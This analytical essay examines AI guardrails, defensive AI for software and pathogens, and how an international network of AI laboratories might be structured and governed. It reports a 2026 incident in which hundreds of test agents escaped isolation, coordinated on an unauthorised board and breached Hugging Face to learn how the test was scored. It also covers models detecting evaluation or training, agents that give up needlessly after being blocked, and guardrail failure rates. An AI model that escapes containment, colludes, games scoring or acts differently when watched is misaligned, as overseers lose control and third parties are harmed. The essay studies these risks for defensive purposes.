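An agent that runs a hospital's computers might propose to delete an old backup, under a safety rule that forbids harming patients. The deletion has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule if the rule covers only direct injury, and a 4% chance if it also covers the loss of medical records. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion because the risk is above that limit under one plausible reading of the rule. A guardrail that averaged the two risks, with a 20% weight on the broader reading, would calculate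 a risk of 0.88% and allow the deletion.

The probability of harm at which a guardrail should block an action depends on the stakes. If the harm would be a thousand times as bad as blocking a useful action, the agent should go ahead only when the probability of harm is below roughly 0.1%. The probabilities also have to be calibrated, so that events the system gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. A guardrail that estimates 0.1% when the true figure is 1% would let through actions ten times as likely to cause harm as its operator intended.

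*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold more precisely. Its guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if the system withholds it. This keeps the guardrail from blocking harmless answers just because the world is already dangerous. The guardrail measures the difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm, and withholds the answer if the difference reaches a threshold α.

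In log-odds, an answer that raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69, while one that raises it from 10% to 12% adds only 0.20. With α at 0.5, the guardrail blocks the first answer and releases the second, even though the first adds 0.1 percentage points of risk and the second adds 2. Anyone who cares about the expected number of victims would want the opposite, so an operator would probably also need a limit on the absolute increase.

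Small increases can also accumulate. If twenty answers each add 0.1, they all pass, but together they can raise a 1% risk to 6.9%. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment, but they have to assume that a perfectly honest predictor behind the guardrail would stay within that limit.

### What LawZero has shown so far

The 2026 paper's main result concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would push the risk of a chosen harm above the overall limit even with the guardrail in place. The bound is

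P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

When randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that the trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate the danger on many questions, consistently enough for a harmful plan to succeed. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, and so does not directly favor dangerous predictors.

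These are plausible reasons, but the inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, and the paper measures neither. R would be especially hard to measure. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers cannot simply collect a large sample of accurate ones and count how many are dangerous.

The argument also leaves out mistakes caused by a lack of data or compute, deliberate misuse, inputs designed to trick the system, and agents built on top of the system. It covers only a single predictor, whereas a network might have five laboratories running predictors that influence each other. It sets requirements for converting ordinary text into records of who claimed what, but does not include a finished method. When LawZero announced the paper, it claimed that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theory supports this only if its assumptions hold.

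In the latest design, an extra component called the Explainer generates possible explanations, and the predictor estimates how likely they are. LawZero describes this as a way to allow creative thought without giving up safety. It also provides a test, because the predictor's direct answer should agree with the one it reaches through the explanations.

Suppose an agent is about to email a file to an outside address, and a guardrail blocks any action with an estimated risk of harm above 5%. An AI system estimates a 30% chance that the file contains passwords. It also estimates that sending the file would cause harm with probability 50% if it contains passwords and 1% if it does not, which makes the total risk 15.7%. If the same system estimates the risk at 2% when asked directly, the guardrail would block or allow the email depending on how somebody phrased the question.

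*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether current language models have this consistency without special training, in cases where they must infer the hidden fact from evidence. It cites earlier work in which models broke simpler rules of probability, such as the rule that two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone. Those failures are a good reason not to treat a chatbot's stated probability of harm as if it came from Scientist AI.

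The case for the system is still mostly theoretical. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models. LawZero (2026) said in July that compute donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA would help it train and evaluate core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, still described the system as one researchers were building.

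### How well current guardrails work

Other researchers have tested simpler guardrails on working agents, and the results vary widely. *OSGuard* (2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a computer. One was the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to judge each action. It classified 60.2% of actions correctly and caught 48% of the unsafe ones.

The protection a guardrail with a 48% catch rate provides depends on the attack. If its errors are independent, an attack that needs five unsafe steps and ends at the first block succeeds only 3.8% of the time. But if the agent needs just one unsafe step and can try five different versions of it, the attack succeeds 97.5% of the time. A guardrail therefore has to keep a record of what it has blocked, and somebody has to stop an agent that keeps trying.

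Specialised training helps guardrails considerably. *StepGuard* (2026) trained a guardrail to check each step an agent takes, and tested it on two sets of attacks on agents (AgentDojo and AgentDyn) and one set of harmful tasks (AgentHarm). Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test | Harm, no guardrail | Harm, StepGuard | Useful work, no guardrail | Useful work, StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 | 1.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
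| AgentDyn | 21.2 | 9.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9 | 52.8 |

On AgentDojo, the guardrail stops nearly all attacks without reducing the agent's useful work. On AgentDyn, almost half of the attacks still succeed and the agent does less useful work, so a laboratory that looked only at the AgentDojo result would be far too confident in the guardrail.

Guardrails can create new problems. Reviewers for *AgentGuard* (2026) examined 300 runs of a coding agent and counted 129 in which its guardrail prevented an abnormal action. But in seven runs the guardrail introduced abnormal behaviour that the unguarded agent had not shown, and in 55 the agent left harmless work undone. Agents often gave up after being blocked when they could have continued safely.

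Some rules can be enforced without estimating probabilities. For example, a bank can write a program that blocks any transfer above a set amount unless it has a second signature, and an AI agent cannot persuade the program to make an exception. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that unguarded agents broke rules of this kind in 20% to 78% of runs. Enforcing the rules in code prevented all of these violations by construction, and the agents completed at least as much useful work. However, somebody has to state each rule exactly, which is easy for a bank transfer but very hard for "do not help anybody make a weapon".

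The Safeguarded AI programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, aims to extend such guarantees to harder problems. Its approach starts with a mathematical model of a system, such as a power grid, and an exact statement of what must not happen. An AI system then proposes a way to run the grid, with a proof that the risk stays below a set level. A simple program checks the proof, so the operators do not have to trust the AI that wrote it. The proof does not cover hazards that the model leaves out, so the operators still have to trust the model.

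### Defending software

Cyber defence looks like the most promising area for the network, because AI can already do much of the work. An AI system can read a program and feed it unusual inputs until something goes wrong. It then finds the faulty code, rewrites it, and reruns the program to check that the repair works and has broken nothing else.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested such systems in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software, and the finalists' systems searched for them without human help. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. Planted flaws make success easy to count, but they may differ from those that a skilled attacker would look for. Flaws that a laboratory finds but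 cannot repair are also a risk, because an attacker could steal the details and use them.

Formal verification rules out whole classes of software flaws. Programmers specify exactly what the software should do, then write a mathematical proof that the code always does it, and a computer checks the proof. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports that verifying about 8,700 lines of code took roughly 20 person-years of work on the proof and the tools for it. Large programs have millions of lines, so the amount of work required has kept the method rare.

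AI could greatly reduce the work of writing the proofs. As with ARIA's approach, a wrong proof would fail the check, so a laboratory could use an AI system to write them before knowing whether the system is safe in general. The proofs would still not protect against an error in the specification or an attack on something they do not cover, such as the hardware or an employee's password.

### The attack on Hugging Face

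An incident in July 2026 gives some idea of what a defence would face. OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking abilities when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

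METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI had supposedly isolated the agents from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test was scored.

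A guardrail that checked each action separately could have missed much of this. One agent leaving a note for another looks harmless unless you know that hundreds of agents are working together. A defence would have to monitor whole groups of agents and the channels between them. It would also have to test whether the agents are really isolated, because in this case their developer wrongly believed they were.

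The delay also matters, since a week passed between the end of the attack and OpenAI's finding about its source. A defender would have needed both Hugging Face's view of the intrusion and OpenAI's records of what its agents were doing. In a network, the two organisations might be in different countries. An agreement to exchange such records within hours could be as useful as a better detection system.

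### Defending against pathogens

Biological defence can begin before anybody has made a pathogen. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and refuse any that match. AI tools for designing proteins make this screening harder, because they can propose a protein that has a different sequence from a dangerous one but may work the same way.

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) describes a test of four programs that screen DNA orders. The researchers used AI protein design tools to create more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, and the programs missed many of them. After their developers updated them, the programs caught on average about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The test took place entirely on computers, so it does not show how many of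 the variants would have been harmful. Screening protects only against people who order from a company that uses it.

If screening fails, early detection can still limit the damage. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything unfamiliar that is becoming more common, even if no doctor has yet recognised the disease. If an outbreak doubles every three days, detecting it nine days earlier means one-eighth as many infections when the response begins. AI could help distinguish a new threat from the many harmless microbes in a sample, but governments would still have to collect the samples and act on the warning.

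### Measuring danger

All of this depends on measuring what a system can do, what it does when nobody asks it to cause harm, and whether the safeguards around it hold. A system can score well on one of these and badly on another. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had the skills the test was meant to measure, but used them on a target outside the test.

Rare failures are particularly hard to measure. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. It takes 300 clean tests to show that the rate is below 1%, and three million to show that it is below one in a million. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, because if 1,200 agents take 1,000 actions each, there is a 70% chance of at least one failure.

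The calculation assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues cites evidence that some systems can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a LawZero experiment on a related ability. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off parts of that activity at random (dropout) or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence was affected.

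All eight models, with between 8 and 36 billion parameters, located the disturbance easily, often with perfect accuracy. Most could not at first tell dropout from noise, but learned to do so from examples in the prompt. Developers use dropout during training, so a model might be able to recognise from its own internal activity that it is in training, however realistic the text it reads. Fornasiere and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, and a model would have to do much more than detect a disturbance to behave well only until training ended.

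The experiment strengthens the case for having each laboratory run its own tests and keep the details from the other laboratories' developers. AI safety institutes already run some tests jointly.

### Objections to the research

Defensive research is dual use, meaning that its results can also be used to harm people. A program that finds software flaws helps attackers if they run it before defenders do, and a study of how to evade DNA screening could serve as instructions. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user might ask Scientist AI how to build a bioweapon. Somebody could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out each answer and reporting the result. They propose using a second copy of the system to check questions and answers, but concede that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

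A network could also favor projects that give attackers very little help, such as verified software, better screening and wastewater monitoring. Searching for flaws is riskier, but it is easier to justify when the laboratory can get a repair installed before anyone else is likely to find the same flaw.

A harder objection is that safety research can make AI more capable, as work on Scientist AI almost certainly would. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it guards, and they hope that Scientist AI will eventually help people build superintelligent AI safely. They reply that a highly capable system without goals is much less dangerous than an equally capable agent. This seems right as long as the laboratory keeps control of the system. A thief who copied it and removed the guardrail could get excellent advice on any project, however harmful. A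 cautious network might therefore start with measurement, verification and screening, and build its own frontier systems only once it could protect them.

A defender that only answers questions may also be too slow against an attacker that acts. StepGuard took about 0.6 seconds to check each action, which is fast enough for many tasks but probably not for a large automated attack. A larger problem is that blocking an action is not always safe. The 2026 argument for Scientist AI rests on the assumption that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but a self-driving car on a motorway can still crash if every option is blocked.

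*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) tested a guardrail that replaces dangerous actions with safer ones in simulated driving. The guardrail, which was trained on the long-term consequences of actions, succeeded in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 in a setting with minimal reasoning. A network could similarly authorise a few defensive actions in advance, such as disconnecting an infected computer, and let software carry them out without waiting for a person, provided that people can easily reverse them.

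The network's defensive work may not be enough against the most capable opponents. Bengio and colleagues say that defending humanity against a rogue system may require a safe superintelligent agent, and that nobody knows whether one is possible. If it is not, the network would have to rely on guardrails, secure software and prevention, which would offer much less protection once a superintelligent rogue AI was loose.

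Yann LeCun disputes the need for such defences. He sees the 2026 incidents as engineering errors, not signs of an existential risk. Some evidence supports him. METR found that the agents focused mainly on how the test was scored, a much more limited concern than seizing power. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Anthropic attributed the breaches to tests it had misconfigured. Better isolation would probably have prevented much of the harm in both cases.

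Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) treats the incidents as cases of misalignment. He stresses that agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals nobody had set. A badly configured test explains how agents could reach the outside world, but it does not explain why hundreds of them joined an attack.

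The two explanations overlap, since a developer can make an engineering error in training a system as well as in isolating it. They differ over what happens as systems become more capable. If LeCun is right, such incidents should become rarer and milder as companies repair the faults that allowed them. If incidents keep recurring in new forms after each repair, Bengio's explanation becomes more likely. An outside body could check this only if companies reported every incident, including those they contained in time.

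## One central laboratory or many sites

Researchers can do some of this work almost anywhere. A team that verifies software or looks for new pathogens in wastewater needs a few dozen specialists and fairly ordinary computers, and a second team in another country costs about as much as the first. Building a frontier system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a large group of people who have trained such systems before. The number of sites therefore matters most if the network plans to build its own frontier systems.

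The founding governments could choose among three structures. They could pay for a single international laboratory and send their researchers there. They could build large facilities in two or three countries, while the other members contribute money, staff or smaller specialised teams. Or each could run its own laboratory, with the umbrella organisation coordinating them, which is closest to the proposal in Bengio's 2023 essay.

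| | One laboratory | A few core sites with partners | Loose network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical mass of talent | Strong, if people will move there | Strong at the core sites | Weak in the smaller members |
| Speed | Slow to set up, then fast | Faster where facilities already exist | Quick to start, slow on large projects |
| Duplicated cost | Lowest | Moderate | Highest |
| Security | One site to guard, but a very attractive target | A few sites to guard | Many sites, probably of uneven quality |
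| If a host turns hostile | The other members lose the laboratory | The other core sites continue | Most laboratories continue, but may be too small to matter |

Duplication is most expensive for the largest training runs. If five laboratories split a budget equally, each can afford a run one-fifth as large as a single laboratory could. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* projects that the cost of the leading run will grow 2.4 times a year. At that rate, each of the five can afford only what the single laboratory could have afforded 22 months earlier. With two core sites, the gap is about ten months. Sharing discoveries would make up for some of this, but five laboratories that start nearly two years behind would still be in a poor position to defend.

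Security also favours fewer sites. If each site independently has a 2% chance per year of losing the network's shared secrets, the chance that at least one of five sites loses them is 9.6%. A single laboratory would attract more determined thieves, but five sites would be safer only if this raised the laboratory's annual risk above 9.6%, nearly five times the risk at each site.

The main argument for more sites is that they limit what the other members lose if a host government turns hostile. With a single laboratory, those members would lose the buildings, the chips and any staff who could not leave. With three equal core sites, they would keep two-thirds of their capacity. In both cases the hostile government would keep a copy of every system on its territory, so spreading the work protects the other members' access but does not stop the host from using those systems.

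### One site, many states

CERN is the usual model for a single laboratory. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 on the border between Switzerland and France, and it had 24 members in 2024. In December 1994 its council approved the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator that no member would have built alone. The machine first circulated a beam in September 2008, broke down nine days later and stayed shut for more than a year. In 2012 physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson. The accelerator cost about 4.6 billion Swiss francs, against an original budget of roughly 2.6 billion.

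CERN shows that governments will pay for a common laboratory for decades, and that unique equipment attracts a critical mass of scientists. An AI laboratory could probably rely on both. But it could not take fourteen years to open, because several generations of chips would become obsolete in that time.

CERN also has much less to protect than an AI laboratory would. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, so a government would gain little by seizing the site. Its 27-kilometre accelerator is too large to steal, whereas a thief can steal an AI system by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

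CERN's work is spread across many sites. The accelerator has to be in one place, but about 170 computing centres in some 40 countries store and analyse the data, and universities around the world built parts of the detectors. An AI laboratory could similarly train its largest systems at one site while researchers elsewhere tested them over a secure connection.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, also has a single site, but its members make the parts at home. The project began with a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. According to slides from the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026), the European Union is responsible for five-elevenths of the construction and each of the others for one-eleventh. The members deliver about 90%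 of the machine as finished components instead of contributing cash.

Nuclear Engineering International reports that construction of ITER began in 2010, with its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, planned for 2018. In 2016 ITER's council moved that date to 2025. Under a plan announced in 2024, research is due to start in 2034, and the project will cost about €5 billion more.

ITER's members like to supply components because the money stays in their own countries and their industries learn how to make them, but the components have to fit together. South Korea and Europe share the work on the nine sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel, and engineers found that the edges of the first sections were too irregular to weld as planned. ITER had to repair them before it could continue the assembly. The pandemic and the difficulty of building the first machine of its kind also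 caused delays, so it is hard to know how much of the delay came from dividing the work.

A network would repeat ITER's mistake if one country prepared the training data, another wrote the training software and another ran the safety checks. Errors in software are easier to correct than errors in steel parts, because teams can combine their work every night and find out at once what fails. The more serious problem is that no country would have a complete system, so any member that left would take an essential part with it and the others would have no backup.

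### Work divided among several countries

The Human Genome Project was much closer to a network. Two US agencies launched it in 1990 with a plan to read the human genetic sequence in fifteen years for about $3 billion. It involved twenty centres in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and China. They declared the sequence complete in April 2003, two years early, after the United States had spent about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

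The Human Genome Project was easy to divide. Each centre sequenced particular stretches of the genome, and a delay at one did not stop the others. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed in Bermuda to release longer pieces of sequence within 24 hours, so no centre could gain much by holding data back. Centres also rechecked samples of one another's work. Competition probably helped too, since the project sped up after a private company, Celera, announced in 1998 that it would finish first.

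Laboratories could divide a search for software flaws or a large set of safety tests in the same way. Training one very large system would be harder to divide. A network could adopt the 24-hour rule for sharing among its members.

The project was also more concentrated than the number of centres suggests. Five centres did most of the sequencing, and one of them, the Sanger Centre in England, did almost a third of the total. A network of twenty laboratories would probably develop a similar core, even if they started with equal status.

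Airbus was a commercial response to an American lead. Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop a large airliner together, because their manufacturers were too small to compete separately. The first aircraft entered service in 1974, and in 2003 Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. The *Blueprint* names Airbus as a precedent for its coalition of middle powers. The precedent is encouraging, but Airbus took more than thirty years to catch up in an industry where an aircraft design can sell for decades, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within months.

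Airbus also had trouble combining the work of different sites. In 2006, wiring from Hamburg did not fit the A380 airliner under assembly in Toulouse, partly because engineers at the two sites used different versions of their design software. The problem contributed to a delay of about two years. An AI network that deliberately kept some of its software separate could avoid the worst of these difficulties by agreeing on a common format for test results and incident records.

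Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites unusually quickly. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, tells its history. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies could manage the arrival of advanced AI. In August 1962 the US Congress provided for a company, COMSAT, to develop a satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to create Intelsat. It launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

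MacAskill and Hadshar attribute the speed partly to the small number of negotiators and partly to a promise to renegotiate later. The interim terms favoured the United States, which started with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. It could therefore block any decision, but to pass important ones it needed other members holding another 12.5% of the total votes. For budgets, contracts and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but could not stop it alone. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the US share at 40%.

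Intelsat held a near-monopoly for more than a decade. Its members privatised it in 2001, after competitors forced down its prices and the end of the Cold War gave the United States less reason to support it.

An AI project could copy Intelsat's interim agreement, which let engineers start before governments had settled every dispute. But its members may not need each other as much as Intelsat's did. A global satellite system is useless without ground stations abroad, so the United States had to win other countries' consent, whereas a country can run an AI system without it. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States does depend on allies to build AI, because it needs chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. They also accept that governments would be less willing to share AGI because of its military value. Armed forces could leave Intelsat to civilians and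 launch their own classified satellites, but the same AI system might both design medicines and plan attacks.

### How projects survive a political rupture

In *The unpeaceful atom*, Lapenko (2026) calls it an illusion that large-scale science can stay outside politics. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested this at CERN and ITER, with opposite results.

CERN's ties with Moscow dated from 1967 (World Nuclear News, *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, 2024). Russia was an observer, not a member, and the CERN council suspended its observer status two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. In December 2023, CERN announced that it would let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). The agreement renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave six months' notice, so the council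 did not need Russia's consent to end it.

Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked at CERN before the war. About 90 found positions in Europe or the United States that let them stay. CERN and its partners had to take over 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in operating costs and replace promised equipment worth 50 million francs. Research teams spent the notice period passing on the Russian scientists' tasks and knowledge, and CERN's research director thought they had mostly succeeded.

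ITER kept Russia as a member. Russian representatives attended the project's June council meeting, according to ITER (2026), and ITER's *Member visit* (2026) describes a tour by the Russian science minister in July. ITER's founding agreement allows members to withdraw after ten years but has no procedure for expelling one. Losing Russia would also leave the reactor short of parts. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, lists 25 systems among the country's contributions, and Russia supplied one of the six large ring-shaped magnets. SpaceWar reports that ITER's director-general has acknowledged administrative and shipping difficulties even with Russia still a member.

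The membership of the two councils probably mattered too. European governments dominate CERN's council, while China and India have seats on ITER's.

ITER's structure held the partnership together, but it would be dangerous for an AI network because a member that supplies something irreplaceable is hard to remove, even if its government has become a threat. CERN's structure is safer because the agreement could lapse and other scientists could take over the work. But CERN's cooperation with Russia did not fully end until 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine, and a hostile government could copy the AI network's model weights in hours. Members would need to be able to cut off a laboratory's access immediately and decide on its membership later.

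At both CERN and ITER, the country that caused the rupture was a partner rather than the host. A closer parallel to a hostile host is the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow. Poland, the Czech Republic and Ukraine left it after the invasion, but could not take its accelerators with them. Russia provides nearly 80% of its budget, and 93% of its employees are Russian, according to Physics Today.

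CERN has kept a limited agreement with JINR, which allows existing work to continue but no new joint projects. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, objects that JINR collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes sanctioned for seeking supplies for the military. Russia already dominated JINR before the war, so a laboratory with more equal members might resist its host for longer, although the host would still control the land, electricity and police.

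### What the AI proposals would build

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which Bengio co-authored, described an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and ITER. The project would bring leading researchers together and give them compute, engineers and access to companies' models to work out how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. It could include people from companies and civil society, and would not have to be an intergovernmental body.

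Ho and colleagues had two doubts about their proposal. The first was that safety researchers may do their best work alongside the people who build frontier systems, so a new laboratory could draw them away from the companies that need them most, though joint appointments would help. The second was that companies might refuse access to their models, because a visiting researcher could copy the weights, imitate a model by collecting its answers, or learn how to rebuild it. Some tests only require sending questions to a model. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, but they may be able to use an older model.

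The number of sites affects both access to companies' model weights and recruitment. A company might lend its weights to one well-guarded laboratory but be much more reluctant to lend them to five in different jurisdictions. Several sites may make recruitment easier, because a researcher who will not leave Toronto for Geneva could still join a laboratory in Toronto. A network that trained its own frontier systems would no longer depend on companies for access, but it would compete with them even more directly for researchers.

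Ho and colleagues also described a Frontier AI Collaborative, which resembles Bengio's network more closely. It would buy or develop advanced systems and could use them to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure and study threats early. They warned that a system capable of such protection could be exceptionally dangerous if misused. This risk is an argument for keeping the most powerful systems at very few sites, even if every member receives the repairs they produce.

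The most centralised proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), in which a consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its scientists would work in separate groups under close monitoring, in one secure facility without an internet connection, perhaps in Singapore. Member states would prohibit everyone else from training a system above a limit on computation, suggested as 10²⁴ calculations. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about twenty times as many, so companies could not have trained another model like it.

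*Taking control* (2023), a related policy proposal, argues that a global cap on compute would let the consortium do its research without getting caught in a race. Most of MAGIC's safety benefit therefore comes from the ban, not the single site. If other countries or companies ignored the ban, the consortium would be one more competitor, and its precautions would probably slow it down. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether a ban was politically feasible.

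They conceded that a single centre could limit innovation and that researchers could contribute remotely. As an alternative, they suggested fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and cited Bengio. They expected this arrangement to be harder to secure and control.

The *Blueprint* proposes a "semi-distributed structure" with fewer core facilities than member states, because each facility needs a critical mass of talent. Members could also link data centres in different countries, although chips in one place would perform somewhat better. The partnership would run many small experiments and a few large projects that tried different approaches. CERN and the Human Genome Project also combined a concentrated core with a wide group of partners. The number of core facilities remains open, and it matters because a partnership with only one would have CERN's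 structure and depend on a single host.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat model into a detailed design. The founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries important to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would have 52% of the votes and half of the data centres. Companies would develop the AI under contract, and members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

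Several measures would stop the United States from taking over. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock the weights. With nine founders, the United States would need the agreement of five others.

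These measures could give a single project some of the protection of a network, but they have gaps. A data centre normally needs the weights in usable form while the system is running, so a government that seized the building then might be able to copy them. If any founding government could use the switches alone, a hostile one could turn off the defence just when the others needed it. Requiring two or three governments to act together would reduce this danger but make an emergency shutdown slower.

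### Whether to have a single Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one project with several on racing, concentration of power and security. It tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power, but stresses that the answer is very unclear.

A single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but it would also remove some benefits of competition, such as the incentive to examine rivals' systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could give the West a larger lead, which would leave more time for caution near the end. But China might respond by centralising its own work, stealing the technology or blockading Taiwan.

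Forethought is similarly unsure about security. One project would have fewer systems to protect and could call on a government's best security experts. But it would also provoke more serious attacks, possibly before it was ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be more exposed than several small ones.

The clearest difference is how much power a single project would concentrate. With only one project, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice that somebody had given an AI system a secret loyalty to its makers. The project would also work more closely with the government. Rules could limit what it did, but Forethought doubts that they would hold once the project had become very powerful. A monopoly can repeal its own rules, and its customers have no rival to switch to if it abuses them.

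Forethought's 2026 design seems to contradict this conclusion, since it would give one project a near-monopoly. Its main defence is that several governments would constrain each other. That defence depends on the United States honouring the locks after obtaining AGI. Bengio's network relies less on such restraint if other members have working systems on their own territory.

Both analyses concern the development of AGI in general, whereas a defensive network would exist alongside private companies. Having only one site could not stop those companies from racing, which weakens the main argument for centralising. The main argument against it is also weaker, because the network would be less of a monopoly. Scale and the reliability of the host therefore matter more.

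Centralising makes most sense if the members have barely enough chips for one frontier system. Suppose that a useful defensive system requires 60,000 chips and the members have 100,000. If they split the chips evenly between two sites, neither could build the system, so the second site would not serve as a backup. A single site would also bring the scarcest experts together and give thieves fewer places to attack. If the members chose a host that they all trusted, losing the site might be less dangerous than never having an adequate system.

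The argument for using many sites is that nobody can reliably choose such a host. A laboratory may have to remain trustworthy through several elections, and its members cannot move a data centre when they notice that the host's government is changing. A small neutral country would be less able to exploit the laboratory than a great power, but a larger neighbour could pressure it more easily. With 200,000 chips instead of 100,000, the members in the example could run three sites of about 67,000 each. Any one site could build the defensive system, and losing one host would leave two sites.

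The members therefore need to determine how much compute an adequate defence requires, and whether they have enough for at least two complete sites. If data centres in different countries could train one system together, each site might need less compute of its own. But the members would have to test whether the remaining sites could continue after one disconnected, because a joint training run that stops whenever a member leaves has the same weakness as ITER.

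If the members can afford two or three complete sites, a few core sites with partners look better than one central laboratory or many sites. The partners could verify software, screen DNA orders and test the core sites' systems without paying for frontier training. If the members can afford only one site, they could still keep an encrypted copy of its AI system's weights in another country, along with enough chips to run the system there. Running a finished system takes far fewer chips than training one, so the members could keep their existing defences even if they lost the ability to build new ones.

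## How the network would be governed

A copy of the network's work in another country is useful only if somebody has the authority to open it after a host turns hostile. In his 2023 essay, Bengio gave the umbrella organisation some powers over the laboratories but left the founding governments to settle most of the chain of control.

### From governments to laboratories

The founding governments would provide most of the money. If the umbrella organisation pooled only part of it, as Bengio suggests, the rest would presumably go directly from each government to its own laboratory. The more money is pooled, the less power each host has over its laboratory. Suppose that each laboratory's budget is proportional to its host's contribution. If the governments pool nothing, every laboratory depends on its host for its whole budget. If they pool half, a host that contributes 40% of the total still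 provides 70% of its own laboratory's budget, and one that contributes 10% provides 55%. If they pool everything, these shares fall to 40% and 10%. But the umbrella organisation would then control every laboratory's income, so whoever took it over would have power over them all.

Bengio expects the umbrella organisation to update its safety standards over time. To enforce them, it would need inspectors and the power to cut off a laboratory's access to pooled money or compute. It would probably also need authority to limit the pace of research and require joint approval for dangerous steps, though he does not discuss such authority.

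Each laboratory could decide for itself whom to hire, which ideas to test and how to run its experiments. Bengio wants the laboratories to pursue independent approaches, which they could not do if the umbrella organisation chose their methods. Some decisions would be hard to assign. A laboratory would normally choose its own training software, but if four laboratories already use the same program, the fifth laboratory's choice determines whether a flaw in it could affect the whole network.

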